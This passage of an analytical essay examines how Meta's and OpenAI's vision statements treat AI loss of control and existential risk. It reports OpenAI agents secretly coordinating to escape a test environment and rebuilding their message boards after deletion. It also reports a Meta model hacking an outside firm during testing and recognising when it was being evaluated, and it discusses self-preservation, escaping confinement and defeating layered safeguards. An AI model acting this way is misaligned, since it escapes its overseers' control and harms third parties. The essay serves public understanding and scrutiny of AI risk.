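# Loss of control and existential risk in AI companies' vision statements: what is left out and how the omission is assessed

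## Loss of control, existential risk and what counts as leaving them out

Companies that develop advanced artificial intelligence, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, have published texts about the future they mean to build, often as letters or essays from senior leaders. Many of these texts concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match people across most cognitive work, or superintelligence, which would far exceed people in most or all of it. Some researchers believe that such systems could escape human control and, at worst, cause human extinction. Some company authors discuss that possibility at length, while others mention danger only in general terms, argue that a different danger is greater, or leave the matter out.

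It is hard to establish that an author has left out loss of control or existential risk, because "loss of control" has several competing definitions and people use "catastrophic" and "existential" loosely. Readers also don't expect some documents, such as product announcements, to cover human extinction.

### Terms that run together

Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific assessment with more than 100 contributing experts, uses a narrower definition, in which regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) defines it more broadly, as the point where developers can no longer reliably predict or steer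 a system, which can include failures that engineers later repair.

Older writing on AI safety mostly treated the matter as all or nothing. A capable system stayed under human control or it did not, and if it did not, humanity's survival was at stake. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts that view with newer work that treats loss of control as a matter of degree. The most developed scale comes from Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *The Loss of Control Playbook*, a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. They placed 12 scenarios from the literature on two axes, severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm), and drew three degrees from the result:

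- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience, and people can contain it fairly easily.
- Bounded loss of control causes great damage, and containing it is difficult and perhaps very costly, but possible.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as human extinction would be.

Stix and colleagues concede that the boundaries are rough, but the scale does distinguish between an AI escaping control and human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adds that even an irreversible loss of control need not kill everyone. People might survive on the margins of a world they no longer control. That would still be an existential catastrophe, because existential risk includes any permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction.

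In a slower version, which Bengio and colleagues call passive loss of control, people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they stop directing their own institutions, even if no system rebels. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) makes the related point that humans can lose control through sufficient disruption without any AI gaining it. The passive version matters when reading company texts because an author could describe it enthusiastically, as convenience, without ever using the term.

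Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims that conflict with those of its developers or users. It is a property of the system and one possible cause of losing control, but either can occur without the other. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. The agent had learned the wrong goal, but the researchers had not lost control of it. Stix and colleagues argue that an ordinary malfunction in a well-aligned system could set off a loss of control.

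Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death or very large damage, up to and including extinction. Thresholds vary by source. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) study of corporate disclosure, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss as examples of a catastrophic outcome, so a market crash could qualify even if nobody died.

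Loss of control and existential risk can each occur without the other, as two hypothetical cases show. In the first, an AI agent that manages payments copies itself to servers its operators cannot reach and disrupts bank transfers for nine days, until network companies cut it off. People lost control of the agent and the damage was enormous, but humanity was never in danger. In the second, a small group asks an obedient model to help design a pathogen, releases it, and kills everyone. The model followed its users' instructions throughout, and they could have switched it off. A company that devotes a page to engineered pandemics has therefore addressed an existential risk but may not have addressed loss of control.

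### Who writes what, and for whom

A vision statement is a public text in which a company or its leader sets out the purpose and expected future of its AI work. The chief executive often signs it, and its intended readers include the public, employees, possible recruits and investors. No law requires a company to publish one or prescribes its contents, so the author's choice of subjects is informative and an omission breaks no rule.

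Staff who deal with governments write policy papers for a narrower audience of legislators and officials, usually to argue for particular rules, spending or institutions. The papers are not binding, but an author who asks a government to act generally has to explain the danger.

A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying severe risks from its models and deciding what to do about them. Safety and policy staff write it for colleagues, regulators and outside researchers. Bengio and colleagues describe the typical framework as a set of if-then commitments, in which the developer takes stated precautions if a model reaches a stated threshold. Some frameworks include their own accounts of loss of control. Companies began writing frameworks voluntarily and can revise them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a graded comparison of nine developers, records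 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or voided earlier pledges to pause unilaterally. European and Californian rules now impose some legal duties for this kind of work.

Companies publish model reports, usually titled "model card" or "system card", when they release a particular model. Technical staff write them for customers and researchers, describing how the company trained and tested the model and what limits it found. Model reports also began as a voluntary practice. Although they are good evidence about one system, a reader can learn little from them about the future the company expects.

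A filing to investors carries the most legal weight. US-listed companies must file an annual report, the 10-K, that includes a section on risk factors. Lawyers and finance staff draft it for shareholders and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. The section covers risks to the company and its investors, so human extinction would be an unusual entry. Filings also leave out some leading developers. Saeri and colleagues sampled publicly listed companies, so their sample excludes OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek.

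A company can therefore leave the risk out of its chief executive's letter and still discuss it in detail in its safety framework. The framework is good evidence that someone at the company has thought about the risk, but it does little to inform a reader who sees only the letter.

### The statement of May 2023

An omission is noticeable only by comparison with something already said, and for company leaders the clearest comparison is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The *Statement on AI Risk* says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to an accompanying note, people find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted to make this easier.

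The heads of three leading developers signed: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Several of their colleagues joined them. The published list gives these names, with the posts the signatories held:

| Company | Signatories |
|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman (chief executive), Ilya Sutskever (co-founder and chief scientist), Mira Murati (chief technology officer), John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba (co-founders) |
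| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis (chief executive), Shane Legg (co-founder and chief AGI scientist), Lila Ibrahim (chief operating officer) |
| Google | James Manyika (senior vice president), Marian Rogers Croak (vice president) |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei (chief executive), Daniela Amodei (president) |
| Microsoft | Kevin Scott (chief technology officer), Eric Horvitz (chief scientific officer) |
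| Inflection AI | Mustafa Suleyman (chief executive) |
| xAI | Igor Babuschkin and Tony Wu (co-founders) |

The organisers confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*. On the day of publication, Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) reported that neither Elon Musk nor anyone from Meta had signed. CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon. Musk's absence is weak evidence of indifference, since two months earlier he had signed a longer letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development. Leaders at OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had declined to sign that letter. The new one-sentence statement was less demanding because it proposes no specific remedies, as Cheddar's *Artificial intelligence raises risk of extinction, experts warn* noted.

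The statement is a limited baseline because it mentions extinction but not loss of control. A signatory worried only about engineered pandemics could have signed it in good faith. Its signatories were also individuals rather than companies. When Altman or Amodei later publishes a vision of the future that omits extinction risk, a reader can compare it with a view its author publicly endorsed. Meta's leaders did not sign, so their texts have to be compared instead with the subjects they choose to raise.

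A signature also does not establish whether the danger is real. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find extinction through loss of control plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. An author who shares that judgement may leave the subject out as unfounded.

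### Five kinds of treatment

Sorting texts like these only by whether they mention the risk is too coarse. The five labels below are a reading aid and do not come from any company or assessor. The passages are invented.

| Treatment | Invented passage | Why it belongs there |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | "Within ten years everyone will have an assistant that outthinks any expert, and life will be richer for it." | The author predicts AI beyond human ability and mentions no danger. |
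| General mention of risk | "A technology this powerful carries risks, and we will release it with care." | The author concedes that something could go wrong and does not say what. |
| Named but rejected or ranked below another risk | "Some fear that AI will escape our control. The greater danger is that a few firms will own it." | The author knows the concern and gives a reason for putting it second. |
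| Named as serious | "We may build systems that nobody can stop, and the result could be human extinction." | The author treats both loss of control and extinction as live possibilities, with no response. |
| Named with a measure or a condition for stopping | "A model that evades our monitors could escape our control. If tests find one, we will halt its training until outside reviewers are satisfied." | The author ties the risk to an observable trigger and an action. |

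Loss of control and existential risk need separate labels. A page on AI-designed pathogens that could wipe out humanity would be labelled "named as serious" for existential risk and "silent" on loss of control. Longer essays can also contain passages that need different labels. If a founder calls extinction a real danger on page two and argues on page nine that concentrated power is worse, a fair account reports both passages.

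The order of the rows does not rank the statements by quality. An author who names the risk and disputes it gives critics something to examine, unlike one who writes "we will release it with care". A promise to "slow down if necessary" does not qualify for the bottom row, because no outsider could tell when slowing down had become necessary.

Saeri and colleagues use a simpler test, counting an acknowledgement whenever a company recognises that an AI risk exists or is relevant, whether or not it describes a response. This test suits a survey of 200 companies, but it does not distinguish between "named as serious" and "named with a measure".

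### Why a word search is not enough

Searching a letter for "loss of control" and "extinction" can miss relevant passages and return irrelevant ones. Authors may instead write of rogue AI, takeover, systems that resist shutdown, or models that "undermine human control", a phrase that Stix and colleagues quote from Google DeepMind. "Loss of control" can also refer to a skid in car safety or a leak of personal data in cybersecurity, so a match in a vehicle maker's filing may have nothing to do with humans losing control of AI.

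Researchers who search by keyword still end up reading the results. Bareis and colleagues searched two academic databases for combinations of terms such as "existential risk", "human extinction" and "rogue AI". They found 233 records, removed 45 duplicates, and read the rest to identify 81 relevant papers. Saeri and colleagues searched company documents for 165 terms, including "AI", so the search extracted the text around every use of that word. A language model and then human reviewers judged what the passages meant. The list omits "loss of control" and "extinction", which would be a serious gap if the search alone had classified the passages.

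Human coding also introduces error. In that study, pairs of coders independently judged whether a passage acknowledged any risk at all, and their agreement ranged from 0.43 to 0.72 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The wording of a disputed text is therefore better evidence than anyone's label for it.

A chief executive's letter may contain one sentence on safety and a link to a forty-page framework. It is sensible to classify the letter as mentioning safety in general terms with a link, and to assess the framework separately. It would be wrong to say the letter omits the subject, or to treat everything in the framework as part of the letter.

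Whether a document's failure to mention extinction counts as an omission also depends on its genre. Saeri and colleagues excluded product announcements and job postings from their sample, and the absence of extinction from either would be uninformative. It matters more in an essay on how superintelligence will change human life, especially if the author discusses other dangers at length or has previously called extinction risk a global priority. A short letter about a new product line falls in between, and the case for calling it an omission there depends on how much of the future the author claims to describe.

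## Meta: two letters on personal superintelligence

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, has published two texts about what he calls personal superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability that works for one person and pursues that person's goals. The first is a letter of about 600 words from July 2025, and the second is an essay of about 6,500 words from August 2026. Meta's leaders did not sign the extinction statement of May 2023, but both texts predict superintelligence within years and describe how it will change daily life, so it is fair to ask what Zuckerberg thinks could go wrong.

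### The letter of July 2025

Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter by Zuckerberg dated 30 July 2025, begins by reporting that Meta had seen its AI systems start to improve themselves, slowly but undeniably. This bears directly on control, because a system that keeps making itself more capable may outpace the people supervising it. Zuckerberg did not draw that connection, but took the self-improvement as a sign that superintelligence was "now in sight" and went on to discuss the history of farming, personal growth and smart glasses.

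Zuckerberg discussed safety in three sentences near the end. He wrote that superintelligence would "raise novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be rigorous about mitigating them and careful about what it chose to open source. The third sentence returns to empowering people as much as possible. He did not mention alignment, loss of control or extinction. He did warn that superintelligence could become a force for replacing large parts of society, but he was criticizing rivals who, in his telling, want to automate all valuable work. That warning concerns what people choose to build, and he assumed they could control the result.

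The letter mentions risk in general terms. Its phrase "novel safety concerns" might include loss of control or extinction, but a reader can't tell whether it does.

Only the remark about open source pointed to a change in what Meta would do. Meta had long favoured open-sourcing its models, which here means publishing them so that anyone can download, run and modify them. In *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, a report for Fortune the next day, Nolan (2025) read the remark as a hint that the company might be preparing to scale this back.

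### The essay of August 2026

Zuckerberg set out the thesis of his second letter in a Wall Street Journal op-ed in late July 2026. Digi24's *Mark Zuckerberg, editorial în WSJ despre viitorul Inteligenței Artificiale* reprinted it in Romanian. The full version, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, followed on 10 August and covers both existential risk and loss of control. One section has "Addressing Existential Risk" in its heading, and another is headed "Maintaining Control of Superintelligence".

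He describes the danger briefly, saying that AI might gain so much power that at best it stops serving humanity's interests and "at worst puts humanity in peril". He never uses "extinction", and "existential risk" appears only in the heading.

He has much more to say about alignment. He argues that most labs treat it as a way to enforce one central set of values, citing a leading model that refused to help draft a letter to parents on the grounds that standardised testing is unethical. He wants alignment to mean that an agent shares its user's goals rather than the company's, within legal and safety limits. He also expects the market to produce this kind of alignment, because people will not trust sensitive tasks to an agent that works against them. If billions of people are using and scrutinising agents, he reasons, alignment "to individuals' interests" must by then have been achieved.

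The essay's most alarming passage is about self-improving AI. Zuckerberg writes that once AI systems can improve themselves without human help, any lab that does not give them substantial computing power to do so will fall behind. But he also writes that one such system could become efficient enough to outweigh everyone else combined, and so become "the singular superintelligence we fear". In 2025 he had welcomed the early signs of AI self-improvement.

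| Subject | July 2025 letter | August 2026 essay |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment | Absent | Redefined as sharing the user's goals |
| Self-improving AI | A welcome early sign | A way for one system to outweigh everyone else |
| Loss of control | At most part of "novel safety concerns" | Discussed under its own heading |
| Extinction | At most part of "novel safety concerns" | "Peril" for humanity, without the word |
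| Open source | Care needed over what to release | Restriction would be a mistake, and Meta will resume some releases |
| Main danger | Rivals automating people out of their roles | Superintelligence in the hands of a few, or of one AI |

The essay as a whole belongs under "named but rejected or ranked below another risk" for both loss of control and existential risk, although its passage on self-improvement alone would count as "named as serious". Zuckerberg gave the ranking most plainly in an interview for Axios' *Zuckerberg*, where he said he was "more worried about centralization" than about any of the specific risks others raise. In the essay, he lists rule by AI itself among the forms of concentrated power, which makes loss of control one case of the larger danger he describes. He also writes that falling behind other countries in AI would almost certainly be a bigger national security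 problem than any specific issue in its development.

Zuckerberg does not consider passive loss of control, the gradual handing over of decisions to AI. The agent he describes works day and night on its user's relationships, health, career and finances. He says each person will become more capable of shaping the future, but does not explain how people would notice if the opposite were happening.

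### Whether anything would make Meta slow down

The 2026 essay contains two if-then statements. In the one on biological and chemical weapons, Zuckerberg writes that if harmful examples begin to emerge, "we should adjust our strategy". PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once*, a close reading by a marketing trade publication, points out that he gives no threshold, monitoring mechanism or decision procedure. Waiting for harmful examples is also a poor plan because the first one might be a pandemic.

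He wants all labs to monitor what self-improving systems are aiming at and whether people can still control them. If there is "any indication of harmful behavior", the labs should "coordinate and adjust appropriately". That threshold is low, and a strict reader could say that labs have already met it. The response is vague, because "adjust" could mean halting a training run or rewording an instruction.

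He comes closest to accepting delay in a passage about competition. Where American labs lead by more than a few months, he writes, taking more time to mitigate new risks "may lead to safer solutions". Where the lead is shorter, delaying a release by even a month might lose it. His case for delay therefore depends on the size of the lead rather than the danger, and it offers no reason to stop to a lab that found something frightening while three weeks ahead.

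Meta's firmest commitment is that its independent directors will approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. This lets someone other than the chief executive block a release, and outsiders could check whether the commitment was kept if Meta published the criteria. But the directors' power covers only releases, and a self-improving system could do damage inside the company. If the board blocked a release but Meta kept training, the company would be following the course Zuckerberg calls the most dangerous, in which labs train powerful models and keep them for themselves.

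The essay contains no commitment to pause and no trigger specific enough for an outsider to check. Zuckerberg also does not refer readers to Meta's separate safety framework, the Advanced AI Scaling Framework.

### The case for distribution as safety

Zuckerberg calls balance of power "the foundation of safety", and the argument behind the phrase deserves a careful statement.

Zuckerberg argues that people's values conflict, so any single system acting for all of humanity would have to put some people's values ahead of others'. Better engineering cannot remove that conflict, in his view. Even a system that obeyed its makers perfectly would leave everyone else dependent on the makers' goodwill, and he thinks history gives little reason to rely on the goodwill of absolute rulers. He concludes that a "singular benevolent superintelligence" cannot exist.

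If many people hold comparable systems, nobody has to be benevolent. Zuckerberg imagines a world where one person has a superintelligent lawyer and wins cases that deserve to fail. If everyone had such a lawyer, the courts would be fairer than they are now. Similarly, one person with a superintelligence for hacking could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to find and repair weaknesses. A constitution that divides power is similar because it should survive a bad officeholder.

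The plan is attractive for safety because it tolerates failure. If one lab's alignment work goes wrong, systems from other labs, with other values, can still respond. Nobody would have anything comparable to respond with if the lab that lost control were the only one with superintelligence. Zuckerberg doubts that anyone can count on a superintelligence being benevolent, and this plan has the advantage of not relying on that.

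There is some evidence that defenders suffer when they lack access. After OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, its staff tried to analyse the attack logs with closed commercial tools. The Indian Express' *Personal AI for everyone, billions for data centres* reports that those tools treated the logs as potentially malicious, so Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model that it could download and run on its own machines. Zuckerberg cites the episode as a case of open models helping to patch vulnerabilities, but the newspaper describes only log analysis. In both accounts the help came after the break-in, so the case supports giving defenders good tools but is little evidence of whether they could contain a system that was still active.

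### An agent that stops obeying its own user

In all his examples, Zuckerberg assumes that the AI obeys its user. The superintelligent lawyer argues the client's case, and the security system protects its owner. If an agent starts to pursue its own aims, its user has lost control of it, whether or not other people have agents too.

Wide distribution does not prevent that first failure, and it multiplies the places where it can occur. If each agent had a one-in-a-million chance each year of escaping its user's control, a billion agents would produce about a thousand escapes a year. In the argument's favour, each escaped agent would start with roughly a billionth of the total computing power, and the other agents could act together against it. A thousand small failures are better than one enormous one, provided that they stay small. The harm would probably stay small if an agent emptied a bank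 account, but it may not if an agent helped to release a pathogen, because that harm does not depend on how much computing power the agent has.

A billion agents may also provide far fewer than a billion separate checks. If Meta supplies most of them, they will run on a handful of models, and every agent that uses a model will share its flaws. Zuckerberg sees part of this problem, since he wants several frontier labs whose models have different values, but his commercial aim is for billions of people to use Meta's models.

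Copies of one company's models may even cooperate against the people running them. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* recounts OpenAI's findings about the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI found that its agents had set up secret message boards to coordinate their way out of a test environment, and set them up again after the company deleted them. The case counts against the assumption that agents will police one another simply because there are many of them, though it does not show that rival systems would collude, since these agents all came from a single developer.

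The claim that mass adoption proves alignment is weaker still. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, the software consultant Jeremy Daly points out that billions of people used Facebook, and that "Adoption only proves adoption". People can observe how an agent behaves in ordinary use, but not how it would behave with more power or less supervision. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* gives a reason for caution, since Apollo Research found that the model had the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed, meaning that it often recognised when it was being tested. The system that worries Zuckerberg most is a self-improving AI, which he writes is "by definition" advancing its own goals. It is not a personal agent, so even billions of satisfied users of personal agents would provide no evidence that it is aligned.

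### Whether many systems could contain one

The essay supplies a number for a harder test. Zuckerberg writes that a self-improving system could in theory get 100 times as much intelligence, or more, out of each gigawatt of power. Let *f* be the share of the world's computing power that the system runs on, and *k* its efficiency advantage over everything else. Its effective computing power is *kf*, and everyone else's is 1 − *f*. It outweighs the rest when

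*kf* > 1 − *f*, which means *f* > 1/(*k* + 1).

With *k* at 100, the system needs 1/101 of the world's computing power, or just under 1%.

Zuckerberg's remedy is for Meta, other labs and cloud companies to build enough capacity to stay competitive in self-improvement while committing "the significant majority" to people's own goals. He gives no figure for the majority. If it were 90% and one self-improving system had the remaining 10%, then by the same formula that system would pull ahead once it was more than nine times as efficient as the rest, well below the hundredfold gain he has in mind. On his own assumptions, a majority of the hardware offers protection only if everyone else gets the efficiency gain too.

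The systems working for people might adopt the same improvements, since he argues elsewhere in the essay that labs copy and absorb innovations within months. If they did, *k* would fall back towards 1 and their 90% would count again. The outcome then depends on whether the copying happens before the leading system can use its advantage, and a few months could be long enough for it to do so. However, effective computing power is only a rough proxy for real-world power, because a system would also need money, equipment and people's cooperation.

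He also suggests that several labs could reach self-improvement at about the same time, so that their systems check each other. He says this works if some of the systems are benevolent, but that there may be no way to expect that. Even if rival systems that nobody directs balanced each other, people could still be left with no say.

Some kinds of attack would also be harder to defend against than others. Software owners can patch their systems, and Zuckerberg expects AI eventually to make most of the world's code verifiably secure. But Daly objects that attackers choose the time and the target, while defenders must protect everything all the time. Biological attacks are harder to defend against than software attacks because a vaccine takes time to develop and distribute, even if AI designs it quickly. Zuckerberg proposes controls on the physical production of harmful materials and faster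 approval of treatments, which would help regardless of who or what caused an outbreak. But these are ordinary public health and security measures that do not depend on everyone having a superintelligence.

The argument is therefore strongest when the threat is a person, company or government that monopolises an obedient system. It also applies to some extent to an escaped agent that starts out weak, because capable defenders might keep a limited loss of control from growing. If a system improves faster than others can copy it, the balance is already lost, and Zuckerberg offers no other way to stop it.

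### The incident disclosed on 5 August

Five days before the essay appeared, Meta disclosed that its model Muse Spark 1.1 had hacked another organisation during a security test. Meta had released the model in July with a safety report that, according to PPC Land, covered loss of control. Griffin and Metz report in *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Bloomberg) that Irregular, an outside company that tests models for Meta, had misconfigured the test environment and left it connected to the internet. The model then exploited a vulnerability in the systems of a third party that Meta did not name. Meta learned of the incident from Irregular. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said the company was investigating and would publish a full retrospective.

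The exercise was a "capture the flag" test, in which the player breaks into a target to retrieve a hidden item. The model was doing the sort of thing its testers had asked for, but in a place they had not meant it to reach. Irregular said that the case involved no sophisticated attack and no escape from a sandbox, the sealed environment in which such tests run. Nobody has reported trying to stop the model and failing, so calling the incident a loss of control would stretch the definition. It is better evidence that a developer may not know what its model is doing. In a letter that month, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) questioned Meta's containment, its real-time detection of anomalies and how it authorises weaker guardrails during tests.

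Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar breaches in the preceding two weeks, and Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) presented Meta's as adding to concern about whether developers can contain such systems. Zuckerberg had already published his thesis by then, so he did not invent it in response to the disclosure, though this does not establish when Meta learned of the breach. He had five days to add a sentence about it to the essay. He mentions the Hugging Face attack, which a competitor's agents carried out, and uses it to argue for open models, but he leaves out the incident involving his own company's model, which can rightly be called an omission. He therefore also leaves unclear whether a model that hacks a stranger's systems meets the essay's main trigger, an "indication of harmful behavior".

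### What the critics found missing

*Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (Chan and Ortutay, 2026) reports the response of Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which grades Meta and its rivals in the *AI Safety Index*. Pointing to the hacking incidents, Aguirre asked what made Meta think that anyone could control something far smarter and faster than people. He described Meta's path as one of "human replacement and disempowerment" and wanted governments to arrange a pause in advanced AI development.

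Casey Newton, who writes Platformer and discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, argued that Zuckerberg treats safety as a matter of who holds the technology, when the question is whether anyone can control it. He found no explanation of how the plan would handle a harm that society cannot correct by trial and error, such as an engineered pandemic. Newton acknowledged that the essay proposes monitoring for self-improving systems. He also reported that Dawn Song, Meta's vice president of AI research, had joined more than 1,100 employees of AI companies in a July statement asking the US government for a framework to slow development.

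Daly found that Zuckerberg never defines superintelligence, and objected to the choice Zuckerberg offers between control by an elite and distribution by Meta. Independent audits, legal liability and regulation of high-risk uses are other possibilities, and none requires a central superintelligence. Daly was scathing about the board, because Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's votes and so decides who sits on it. Zuckerberg had acknowledged in the essay that Meta is founder-controlled, and written that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence, but he can still replace the directors.

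Much of the other criticism had little to do with losing control of AI. Shimabukuro (2026), who wrote his round-up with an AI model's help, reports that Jason Koebler of 404 Media listed several omissions: the use of AI agents for scams and hacking, the environmental impact of data centres, surveillance through camera glasses, and the flood of AI-generated content on Meta's own platforms. Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future told Chan and Ortutay that Zuckerberg was right about open source, but that only Meta would gain if everyone used systems it had designed. Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026) also endorsed the goal but expressed distrust of Zuckerberg. Shimabukuro reports that Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who has argued for distributed AI for decades, agreed with the goal too but disputed nearly everything about the execution.

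Zuckerberg also had supporters. The Week's *Meta* quotes Adam Thierer, who welcomed the essay in National Review as a counterweight to gloom from academics, policymakers and other AI executives, and argued for allowing experiments and dealing with problems as they arise. That policy is reasonable for harms that leave time for a second attempt, a condition Newton had questioned.

Zuckerberg had defended his ranking to Axios before this criticism appeared. He said that putting the technology in everybody's hands was one way to achieve both individual empowerment and checks and balances, and that his view differed from much of what others in the industry were saying. The difference persisted in September, when Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Elon Musk called for "pacing" AI development. Yank-Jacobs (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg's race to the bottom*, noted that Zuckerberg was conspicuously absent.

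## OpenAI: vision statements from 2015 to 2026

Zuckerberg's two letters are about a year apart, but OpenAI's record is much longer because its chief executive, Sam Altman, was writing about superhuman AI before the company existed. OpenAI's writers largely dropped the word "existential" after May 2023, but they continued to discuss human control, and some of their plainest passages about it date from 2026. The texts therefore only partly support critics' frequent complaint that OpenAI used to warn of existential risk and then fell silent.

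### Altman's warning of 2015

Altman was president of Y Combinator, a Silicon Valley start-up incubator, when he published a two-part blog post that The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* dates to February 2015. He argued that people should fear what he called superhuman machine intelligence and that governments should regulate it. In *Machine intelligence, part 1*, he called its development "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity".

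Altman argued that a system could wipe people out without malice, while trying to accomplish something else, because almost any goal could make use of resources that people currently use. Developers typically give a program a "fitness function", a measure to maximise, and programs often maximise it in ways nobody predicted. Survival helps with many goals, so a system could come to protect itself even if nobody had asked it to. Altman also thought that self-improving software would improve exponentially, and that things could then "get out of control very quickly". He allowed that the change might instead be so gradual that people barely noticed it.

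In his second post, *Machine intelligence, part 2*, Altman suggested that beyond a certain checkpoint governments could confine development to computers with no network connection. They could also require a person to approve each round of self-improvement and have outsiders review parts of the code. He doubted that these measures would stop more than accidental errors, since "humans will always be the weak link", and pointed to thought experiments about whether an isolated AI could persuade its guard to release it. He wrote that a good outcome was possible but "not the default case".

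Both risks belong under "named with a measure", because human approval of each self-improvement step is a specific action taken at a set point. But Altman was asking governments to restrain other people, and he had no AI company of his own to slow down. He thanked "especially Dario" (Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic) for reading drafts.

### The two texts of 2023

*Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman published on 24 February 2023, explains how OpenAI meant to approach AGI. He acknowledged that some people in the field consider the risks fictitious, but wrote that OpenAI would "operate as if these risks are existential". That is a rule for acting under uncertainty, not an estimate of how likely disaster is. He also wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI could do the world "grievous harm", as could an autocratic regime with a decisive lead.

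Altman's main safety argument was for gradual release. If OpenAI deployed a series of increasingly capable systems, he argued, people and institutions could adapt while the stakes were low, and there would be fewer situations in which developers had only one chance to get something right. He also listed restraints on OpenAI itself:

- The company's charter included a clause about helping other developers with safety, instead of racing them, late in the development of AGI.
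- OpenAI capped shareholders' returns, partly so that it would have less incentive to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.
- The nonprofit that governed OpenAI could override its commercial interests.

He did not say what would make OpenAI stop. He wrote that the company would "significantly change" its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and harms shifted, but he did not say how anyone would recognise the shift. He wanted public standards for when a developer should halt a training run, but the text itself contains no such condition. Both risks therefore count as "named as serious".

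Astral Codex Ten's *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"* criticized that gap by comparing OpenAI to an oil company that has no regrets about its past, has no plan to stop drilling, and promises to handle climate change superbly at some indefinite point in the future. The worry is that such a company will keep waiting for conclusive proof of a crisis, and that such proof never comes. The analogy is slightly unfair to the restraints listed above, which had some force at the time, but it is right about the lack of a trigger.

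OpenAI published *Governance of superintelligence* on 22 May 2023, eight days before the one-sentence extinction statement that Altman also signed. In it, Altman and two other OpenAI leaders, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, proposed how governments might oversee systems more capable than AGI. They argued that because existential risk was possible, the world could not simply react to problems as they arose. They wanted an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would focus on reducing existential risk. It would have the power to inspect any project above a set level of capability or computing power, require audits and restrict deployment. They also suggested an annual limit on the growth of frontier capability.

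The text's treatment of existential risk is classed as "named with a measure", although the threshold is left blank. The text says much less about loss of control. It describes making a superintelligence safe as an open research question and does not say what an unsafe one might do, so this counts as only a general mention.

They also gave two reasons for building the technology at all. They expected it to lead to a much better world, and they thought trying to stop superintelligence would be risky and difficult, because the cost of building it falls every year and more groups join in. Stopping it would take "something like a global surveillance regime", and even that might fail. But their own proposal needs an authority that can track computing power and energy well enough to cap growth, which is already much of the surveillance that a halt would need. They could have argued that a cap is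 easier to sustain, since everyone still makes progress and has less reason to cheat, but they did not.

### The safety page of 2025

OpenAI's 2025 web page *How we think about safety and alignment* sets out the principles behind the company's safety work. OpenAI wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive suddenly, which would justify treating each existing system with exaggerated caution. It now saw AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers make the next system safe by learning from the current one, and releasing models helps safety.

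The page sorts failures into human misuse, misaligned AI and societal disruption. OpenAI's examples of misalignment include an AI that might "undermine human control", and the company adds that the consequences grow with the AI's power. It also discusses autonomous AI that can replicate, collaborate or adapt its own objectives. OpenAI writes that people must still be able to intervene and deactivate such systems through remote monitoring, secure containment and reliable fail-safes.

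This clearly describes how people might lose control. It falls short of the bottom row of the five treatments because OpenAI did not specify what would trigger the safeguards. The company accepted that a model's risks might one day outweigh its benefits, but it did not consider abandoning the model. It described ways to obtain the benefits anyway, by testing in secure settings, restricting access to trusted users, or releasing tools that the AI has made instead of the AI itself.

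OpenAI relied heavily on what it called defence in depth, a practice borrowed from aviation and nuclear power in which an accident happens only if every layer of protection fails. If each of four safeguards missed one failure in ten, and the misses were independent, only one failure in 10,000 would get past all four. This works well for random faults but much less well against a system that understands its safeguards, because whatever lets it defeat one may let it defeat the others, and the probabilities can no longer be multiplied.

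### MIRI's critique

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns that superintelligence could kill everyone, published *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. The response belongs to a series in which each author speaks personally and not for the whole institute. The author welcomed OpenAI's page and made three criticisms.

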